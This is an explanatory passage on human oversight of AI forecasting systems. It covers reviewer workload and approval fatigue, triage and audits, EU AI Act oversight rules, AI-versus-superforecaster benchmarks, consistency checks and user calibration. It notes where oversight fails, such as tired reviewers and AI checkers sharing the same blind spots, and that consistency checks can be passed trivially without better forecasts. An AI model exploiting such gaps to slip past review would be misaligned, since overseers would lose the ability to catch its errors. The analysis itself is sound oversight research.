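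Suppose an organisation receives 200 forecasts a day, 10 of which contain serious errors. Each check takes 30 minutes, so one person working eight hours can check 16. Checking all 200 would take 100 hours, which is more than twelve people can work in a day.

If 10 of the day's 200 forecasts contain errors and the reviewer checks 16 at random, the expected number of errors found is 0.8, and on about 43% of days the reviewer will find none. Reading faster doesn't solve the problem, because spending two minutes on each of the 200 forecasts would take 6 hours and 40 minutes and leave time for only two full checks.

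A warning flag can help a great deal even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose the organisation flags 20 forecasts because the data were unusual or two models disagreed, and 5 of the 10 errors are among them. A reviewer who checks 16 of the flagged forecasts will find 16 × 5 / 20, or 4 errors on average. That is five times as many as before, even though three-quarters of the flagged forecasts are fine and half of the errors have no flag.

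The table shows what happens if the system improves to 2 errors a day, one of them among the 20 flagged forecasts.

| Errors a day | Found by 16 random checks | Found by 16 checks of flagged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

With 2 errors a day, a reviewer who checks at random finds one about every six days. All these figures assume that a check always reveals the error. If reviewers miss 30% of the errors in front of them, the 4 in the table becomes 2.8.

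A reviewer who checks only flagged forecasts never sees the other 180. In the case with 10 errors, they would miss the 5 that are among those 180. If they instead used 12 checks on flagged forecasts and 4 on a random sample of the rest, they would find about 3.1 errors a day instead of 4. But over 20 working days, the random checks would find about two unflagged errors, enough to show that the flag misses many.

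Errors also differ in how much they cost. A better way to rank checks is by the loss they prevent per hour:

value of a check per hour = chance of an error × chance of finding it × cost of the error / hours needed

Suppose a check always finds the error. If a flagged bread forecast has a 25% chance of an £80 mistake and takes half an hour to check, checking it is worth £40 an hour. If a river forecast has only a 1% chance of an error that would cost £500,000 and takes four hours to check, checking it is worth £1,250 an hour. A reviewer who aimed to find as many errors as possible would check the bread forecast, even though checking the river forecast is worth more.

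### Fatigue among people who oversee AI

The example assumes that the sixteenth check is as careful as the first. But people who keep getting an agent's requests for permission may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*. They suggest looking for signs such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. Either could also mean the reviewer is getting better at the job, so an organisation would still need to test whether the reviewer catches errors.

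Better measurements exist for a similar problem in medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that doctors and nurse practitioners became about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Although these clinicians dismissed reminders and users of agents approve requests, both groups seem to choose whatever lets them get on with their work.

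Usage data that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026 show that experienced users of its coding agent let it work without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to ration their oversight by watching for trouble instead of approving every step, so letting the agent work without approval isn't always a sign of carelessness. However, the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

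*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers that links overseeing AI with mental fatigue. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People also felt more productive with up to three AI tools, but much less so with four or more. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced such fatigue, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

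The survey is weak evidence that oversight causes fatigue. It relies on workers' own accounts, and people with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and be more tired for other reasons. Boston Consulting Group also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it advises companies on how to organise work around AI. The reported differences are moderate, and most users said they had never had this kind of fatigue.

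*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, but some also liked to pick tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. People who ration their own attention may therefore choose pleasant cases over risky ones.

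### What law and theory ask of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to stop a high-risk system or override its output. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which it names explicitly. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

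These requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules do not cover an ordinary forecast of bread sales.

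Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk, but it sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. It also requires providers to enable people to oversee a system, which is different from showing that they catch its errors. The requirement about automation bias looks especially weak. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and usually followed its wrong instructions anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes a reviewer's daily quota, which the employer usually sets.

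The four requirements for effective oversight that Langer and colleagues list set a more demanding standard. They come from Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), who call them *causal power*, *epistemic access*, *self-control* and *fitting intentions*. In terms of the 200 forecasts:

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change or stop the resulting decision | The system places orders before the reviewer has seen the forecast |
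| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise an error and know what to do about it | The forecast cites 212 sources and the reviewer has two minutes |
| Self-control | Command of their own actions | The reviewer is exhausted after seven hours of approvals |
| Fitting intentions | A real wish to do the job properly | The reviewer earns a bonus for speed |

The conditions explain why adding a stop button often achieves little. The button gives reviewers causal power, but they also need epistemic access to know when to press it. As systems become more complex, epistemic access is usually the first condition to fail, and long hours then weaken self-control.

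These conditions also affect who can be blamed. As Langer and colleagues summarise the argument, an effective overseer is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. A company that gives its reviewer too little time to understand the forecasts therefore can't fairly blame that person for the errors they miss. The conditions come from philosophical argument, though, and don't specify how much time or knowledge is enough.

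### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Green (2022) takes the argument further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. In his view, the policies then cause harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a controversial risk score and avoid the question of whether it should use the score at all by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge.

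Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for the decision in question and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and decide whether to approve it. People might still check individual cases, but the agency could no longer assume that their presence makes the system safe.

The first part of this argument is strong, because the experiments on automation bias show that people often miss errors they have the information to catch. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected these systems without the promise of human oversight. Some might have used them anyway, with no oversight. A high burden of proof also has a drawback when the alternative is an unaided official. In the studies of clinical prediction, formulas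 generally did at least as well as professionals, so delaying a sound formula could mean keeping a less accurate process. Agencies would need to apply Green's test to the existing human process as well.

### Ways to spend scarce attention

Most proposals for rationing begin with *triage*, sorting cases by how much attention they need. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and send irreversible, novel or uncertain ones to people. They also propose limiting each reviewer's workload. An organisation would track how long approvals wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. If the load became too high, it would have to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Human capacity would then limit how much the AI may do, whereas most employers would be tempted to let the queue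 grow.

Reviewers can also check the assumptions that forecasts share. If the 200 forecasts rest on ten assumptions, for instance about the weather and a bank holiday, checking each assumption for 30 minutes takes five hours and covers all 200 forecasts, although it misses errors specific to one shop. Reid and colleagues cite research by Barrak on a group of agents in which one plans, one acts and one criticises. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, which suggests that a reviewer with little time should read the plan first.

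Teams have more hours for oversight, and a second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9%. In practice, both may overlook the same subtle errors, or each may rely on the other to be careful. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested two-person crews in a simulated cockpit and found that the crews made as many errors with an automated aid as people working alone. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they review the case separately, as the EU's rule for biometric identification requires. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest working in shifts, rotating between tasks, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved.

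Audits of past decisions can show how often errors occur, but they come too late to prevent those errors. They take a lot of work when errors are rare. If an auditor checks *n* random forecasts and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes about 300 clean checks, or 150 hours at 30 minutes each. If the auditor misses 30% of errors, 300 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 1.4%.

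Reid and colleagues would audit the reviewers as well. An organisation could give people plenty of time to find the errors in past cases, then see how many of those errors reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference would show how many errors reviewers miss because of the workload. They also suggest having reviewers reconstruct how a group of agents reached a decision, and measuring how accurate the reconstruction is and how long it takes. A reviewer who cannot do this after the event has little chance of doing it while the system is running.

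AI assistance could bring the largest gain. Suppose a second AI system reads all 200 forecasts, flags 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 190 sound forecasts. The reviewer receives a list of 17 or 18 forecasts and finds about 7.3 errors in 16 checks. But if both systems use the same underlying model, the second may miss the same errors as the first. If it flags only 3 of the 10 errors, the reviewer finds about 3. Reid and colleagues warn about such shared weaknesses among agents built on similar models. They also recommend that people keep making some decisions themselves, partly to preserve the skill they need to judge the rest.

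### Does rationing only move the trust elsewhere?

Critics can object that each of these remedies replaces trust in the forecast with trust in something else. Triage depends on the flag, and a team depends on colleagues checking independently. An audit depends on its sample and the auditor's ability to recognise an error. An AI checker is another complex system that may need its own overseer, whose work would also need checking.

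The objection is right that none of these remedies removes the need for trust. But moving trust is worthwhile when it ends up on something people can check more easily and more often. A single forecast about colds in 2040 can't be tested now, but some components of the system can. An organisation can learn within a few months how many errors its flag misses by checking a few random unflagged forecasts each day, and it can test an AI checker on old cases where it already knows the answer.

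These tests have to continue, because a flag that worked last year may fail when the forecasting system changes. Suppose the system still makes 10 errors a day after an update, but they are now spread evenly, so that only one is among the 20 flagged forecasts. The reviewer's 16 checks now find 0.8 errors a day on average, no better than choosing forecasts at random. The reviewer is finding fewer errors than before, so the system seems to have improved. Only the random checks of unflagged forecasts, or the eventual outcomes, would show that it still makes as many errors.

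## How well can anyone know a forecasting system's accuracy?

Users can match their trust to a system's accuracy only if someone has measured that accuracy. This is easy for forecasts of bread sales, because a shop learns every evening what it sold, and for hurricane forecasts, because meteorologists can compare decades of them with the storms that followed. It is harder for forecasts of elections, wars and interest rates, because every question is different and many take months or years to settle. The two main public records of such forecasts suggest that in 2026 the best AI systems became about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that settle quickly. The records provide much weaker evidence about accuracy on questions that are unusual or take a long time to settle.

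### Scoring forecasts of different events

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half are *market questions* taken from prediction platforms, for example whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

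Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error, so a lower score is better and the market itself scores zero. Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.03, while one who said 95% has an adjusted score of −0.0075. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the forecasters together.

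The institute then converts the average into a *Brier Index*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On this index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The index is easy to misread as a percentage of right answers. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give the example of a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. This forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

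Metaculus avoids the need for an adjustment by giving a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots the same questions in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) defines the bots' score on a yes/no question as 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave 50% and the professionals gave 61%, the bots score about −20.

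### How close AI is to the best people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. High p-values mean that the test found no clear difference. This can happen because two forecasters are equally good or because the data are too noisy to separate them.

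*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October the superforecasters' index was 68.9 and the best AI system's was 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61. Even the top scores are closer to 50, which a person would get by always answering 50%, than to a perfect score.

The Metaculus record shows a sudden change:

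| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would arise by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points in each direction, so either team could be several points more accurate.

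Most bots are much worse than the best ten. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, and that four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A user who buys an average bot is therefore unlikely to get the accuracy reported in headlines.

### The dispute over parity

The main criticism of the ForecastBench result is *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, already had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

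The difficulty adjustment partly addresses this problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 of the benchmark's forecasts, cites simulations by the institute in which rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking of forecasters, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had drawn a favourable mix of market questions and found almost no effect. But the institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

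Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that they faced severe time limits and that about eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic commercial project uses at least 16. The company cites randomised research in which teams forecast better than individuals.

The Metaculus results counter much of this criticism. In the spring tournament, the professionals' lead almost vanished, even though they had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, which the bots could not see. Good Judgment's reply in July cited Metaculus as showing professionals ahead "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but results published since then don't support it. The company's stronger argument is that the Metaculus questions are all short-term,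 so they can't show whether people keep an advantage on questions that take years to settle.

The third objection is that a system can copy market prices. On market questions, entrants to the main ForecastBench leaderboard see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

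Dominus calculated that submitting the market price shown would have earned an index of about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither was just copying the price. But 442 of the 527 entries tested did clearly worse than the market. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

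Among hundreds of entries, a few will look good by luck. Once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no entry clearly beat the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and luck is a less likely explanation for their results because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The market scores therefore measure what a forecaster, human or AI, adds to the price, and a system that repeats the price adds nothing for someone who can already see it.

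Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* as evidence that superforecasters add more than AI does. In the test, an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of skill. Saying 100% instead of 92% reduced their squared error by 0.0064, but would have increased it by 0.1536, 24 times as much, if the Fed had not cut rates.

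Some sceptics have changed their minds, including the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people but now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) still compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition results. He also works with a company that sells AI forecasts. The evidence suggests that the best systems and the best people are about equally accurate on short-term questions, but it is too noisy to show which are ahead.

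### How long a record must be

Suppose a company's present method is right on 70% of yes/no forecasts, and a supplier says its system is right on 80%. The number of settled forecasts needed to test this is

n = (1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 152

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. In practice, the company would look for a score above about 77% on the 152 forecasts. A system with a true accuracy of 70% would score that high only about once in 40 attempts, while one with a true accuracy of 80% would do so about four times in five.

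Smaller differences require much longer records:

| Accuracy of the present method | Forecasts needed to show that an 80% system is better |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 150 |
| 75% | about 560 |
| 78% | about 3,300 |
| 79% | about 12,900 |

The calculation assumes that the company knows the accuracy of its current method. If it has to estimate the accuracy of both methods, using separate sets of questions, it needs about 290 forecasts from each method. Testing both on the same questions can reduce this number, because the company can then compare them on the questions where they disagree. If the new system alone is right on 12% of questions and the current method alone is right on 2%, about 110 shared questions are enough.

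The forecasts must also be reasonably independent. A system that forecasts 150 local results on one election night may get most of them wrong because of a single error in the polls.

For probability forecasts, the number of questions needed to confirm a lead depends on how much scores vary between questions. The margin of error in Metaculus's spring tournament, which had 99 shared questions, implies a spread of about 18 points per question. At that spread, confirming a true lead of 0.26 points would take nearly 40,000 questions, or almost 400 tournaments of that size. Most users need only enough forecasts to detect a difference that would change what they do, which is usually larger.

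### Rare, distant and one-off events

Forecasts of rare events take a long time to check. Suppose a system puts a river's chance of flooding at 1% a year, and a town wants to know whether the true figure is 2%. With one forecast a year, the town would need about 1,000 years of records. Pooling records from 100 such rivers would reduce this to about ten years, but only if the rivers flooded independently, and one wet winter can flood many of them.

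A system's accuracy on long-range questions is hard to measure because they take so long to settle. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that most of those settled so far are short-term. A good score on forecasts of next month's share prices is weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 will be accurate, because the two kinds of forecast depend on different knowledge.

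For a one-off event, someone has to decide which earlier forecasts are similar enough to count as a track record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes true.

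Alexander also reports that leading human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence, because 5% events should happen one time in 20. Underestimating progress year after year is much stronger evidence that forecasters who are accurate on other subjects are unreliable on this one.

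### Systems that keep changing

A track record applies to the version of the system that produced it. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entry. Metaculus lets developers change their bots during a season, so a season's score may combine several versions. If a supplier replaces the underlying model every three months and a customer gets one settled forecast a day, the customer will have about 90 results for each version, which is too few to tell 80% accuracy from 70%.

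Developers can test a new version on old questions, but its training data may contain the answers, or its search tool may return an article written after the event. Alur and colleagues call this *foreknowledge bias*. They built software to detect such leaks and tested their agent on live markets, where the outcomes were not yet known. A customer can also run the old and new versions side by side on unresolved questions. Where the two give nearly identical forecasts, the old version's record is still useful for judging the new one.

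### Forecasts that change the outcome

Checking a forecast against the outcome assumes that the forecast didn't affect the outcome. Bread forecasts often break this assumption. If the software forecasts sales of 140 loaves and the shop orders 140, the shop will run out after selling 140, and the forecast will look perfect even though customers would have bought 180.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it describes. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance that a street will flood, the council clears the drains, and the street stays dry. The forecast was useful, but its squared error is 0.64. A careless scorer would conclude that the system was inaccurate, and the council might ignore the next warning.

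Researchers call this *performative prediction*. It can reward forecasters who are powerful enough to make their forecasts come true. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to make them be there. He is uneasy about powerful companies controlling highly accurate forecasting systems.

Better records solve part of the problem. Shops can record when they sell out, or a few chosen at random can stock extra bread to see how much they sell. The council can record what it did after each warning, but it can't leave random drains blocked to test the forecast.

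### Consistency checks

Even when nobody can check whether an answer is correct, people may be able to check whether several answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to systems whose answers people struggle to judge. They found, for example, that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse in later years, although a record can only improve or stay the same.

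The simplest check uses an event and its opposite, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass by June and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Then

P(A) + P(not A) = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The two probabilities exceed the permitted total by 10 points, so anyone can tell before June that at least one is too high by 5 points or more. Subtracting 5 points from each reduces the combined squared error whatever happens, from 0.41 to 0.405 if the bill passes and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it fails.

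A trader could also profit from the mistake. Suppose the system would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the bill passes, and 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. A trader can sell it both tickets for £1.10, pay out £1 in either case and keep 10p. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Their software generates related questions and tests the answers automatically.

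Distant forecasts can also be checked for consistency with each other. The agent that gave a 7% chance of colds halving in the United States by 2040 should give at least 7% for the same fall by 2045. The chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either one. It must also equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second if the first happens, so conditional forecasts can be tested before either event happens.

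Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores. Inconsistency is therefore a useful early warning, but passing the checks doesn't prove that a system is accurate. A system that gives every bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing passes the check even if most bills fail. A developer could also guarantee a pass, without improving the forecasts, by having the software subtract the first probability from 100% to get the second.

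### When two systems agree

A second system's opinion is a poor substitute for a track record if both systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For people, Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

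The correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the models share blind spots, because it includes the unavoidable error that any two forecasters share. The Metaculus community's Brier score on the same questions, 0.084, roughly indicates how much error was unavoidable, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Subtracting this shared error leaves a correlation of about 0.5, which is still substantial. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These old models answered without searching for news. Current agents may differ more from each other, or they may resemble each other because they find the same articles.

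Suppose two systems are each right on 80% of yes/no questions. The table shows how often they are right when they agree.

| Correlation between their errors | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.77 | 82% |

Agreement between forecasting systems is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.77, agreement raises the chance of being right by only about two percentage points over a single system. The two agents' close agreement on colds in 2040 may therefore be weak evidence that their forecasts are right.

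A human forecaster's agreement is better confirmation, as long as the forecaster hasn't consulted a similar model first. Spiro found no clear sign that the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved closer to the models' after ChatGPT appeared than new information would explain. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated.

Disagreement between forecasting systems is often more informative than agreement. If one system gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, at least one is off by 25 points or more, so a reviewer with little time has a good reason to look at that forecast first.

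## Can users learn when a forecast deserves trust?

People who use a forecasting system may never see its measured accuracy, so they judge it by what appears on the screen and how earlier forecasts turned out. In experiments, people can learn within minutes to correct for a system whose stated confidence is misleading, as long as they find out immediately, dozens of times, whether it was right. Users get much less feedback than this in most forecasting.

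### How trust forms

Zhang summarises a 2015 review of research on trust in automation by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which divided trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and gender. *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, and *learned trust* depends on experience with the system. A new planner might trust the bread software because they like gadgets, and trust it more in a busy week when they have no time to think. They might then trust it less after its forecasts are wrong two Saturdays in a row, which is the only one of these reactions based on the software's accuracy.

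Before outcomes are known, users have to go by surface cues, such as how confident an answer sounds or how much explanation comes with it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well these cues work. The researchers showed 301 people language models' answers to exam or trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants knew too little to check the answers themselves. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model had assigned to each answer, which users don't normally see.

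On the exam questions, participants generally thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers call the mismatch between people's confidence in the model and the model's own confidence a *calibration gap*. They also found a *discrimination gap*, meaning that people were worse than the models at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's hidden probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hidden probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the models' explanations did not convey.

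The design probably exaggerates the calibration gap. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. A participant who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would have overestimated them here. The discrimination gap is harder to attribute to the design, but the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old.

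In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long explanations had roughly 60 to 120 words and the short ones 20 to 35, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A forecasting agent that attaches a two-page rationale to every probability could gain trust in the same way, even when its evidence is weak.

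Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only responses whose wording matched the model's hidden probability, both gaps narrowed. But participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can find a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

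### Learning to correct misleading confidence

With enough feedback, people can learn how reliable a system's stated confidence is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch coloured dots move on a screen for one second. An AI then said which colour had the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. They did this 50 times in about nine minutes. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

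The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each. In the standard group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was above 50%. The cut-off was about 75% in the overconfident group and about 25% in the underconfident group. In the reversed group, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and usually wrong when its confidence was high.

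| AI's confidence | Best rule for participants | Correct judgements, first 10 → last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% → 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% → 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% → 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% → 69% |

Someone who knew the rule could have scored about 97%. People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end. They finished about as accurate as the standard group, so the misleading numbers did little harm after the first few minutes.

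Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's confidence, *c*, into a perceived chance that it is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the stated confidence. If *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, the person takes the stated confidence at face value. After each outcome, both change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Participants with the overconfident AI started with *b* at about 0.62, so they read a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right. Suppose the AI then makes a mistake at 90% confidence. At the learning rate the researchers estimated for this group, *b* falls to about 0.22, and the person reads a stated 50% as 55%. By the end, the group's *b* was −1.9, and they read a stated 50% as 13%. People with the underconfident AI moved the other way and ended up reading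 a stated 50% as about 92%.

Many participants in the reversed group failed to learn, with 44% right on no more than 60% of the last 20 judgements, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Everyone began by expecting high confidence to mean that the AI was likely to be right. Those who learned reversed that belief, while the others came to ignore the AI's confidence. After the AI made a mistake, learners changed their sensitivity to its confidence about 30 times as fast as non-learners.

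A forecasting system sold in good faith could still have reversed confidence in some situations. Demand software, for example, might be most confident just before a public holiday disrupts sales, because the preceding weeks were so regular. The experiment suggests that many users would start ignoring the confidence figure before they worked out that they should reverse it.

The task was also far easier than forecasting, because the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. The published settings imply that the overconfident AI was right about 1% of the time when it stated 60% and about 95% of the time when it stated 80%, so participants only had to find a cut-off between those two confidence levels. A good forecaster's 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time, so no confidence cut-off can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

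### What people do with the confidence they see

Without feedback, people tend to take stated confidence at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where right answers had high confidence and wrong ones low, and misleading on seven, where right answers had low confidence and wrong ones high. On the other five it was medium.

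Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. People who had started with a right answer gave it up more often when the AI was wrong but highly confident.

The researchers call the helpful labels "well calibrated", but calibration normally describes a whole set of forecasts, and a calibrated system is sometimes wrong at high confidence. The helpful labels always matched whether the advice was right, so the 20-point gain is larger than any system could deliver without access to the answers. Overall, 8 of the 15 high and low labels pointed the right way and 7 the wrong way, which made them almost worthless, yet people followed them. Participants rated the advice with misleading labels as slightly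 less useful (2.09 on a four-point scale, against 2.21). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed which labels were misleading, but the two sets of labels came with different puzzles, which could easily explain such a small difference.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic kind of miscalibration. Participants identified which of three American cities a photo showed. They were right about 65% of the time on their own, and an AI adviser was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 10 photos, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more photos.

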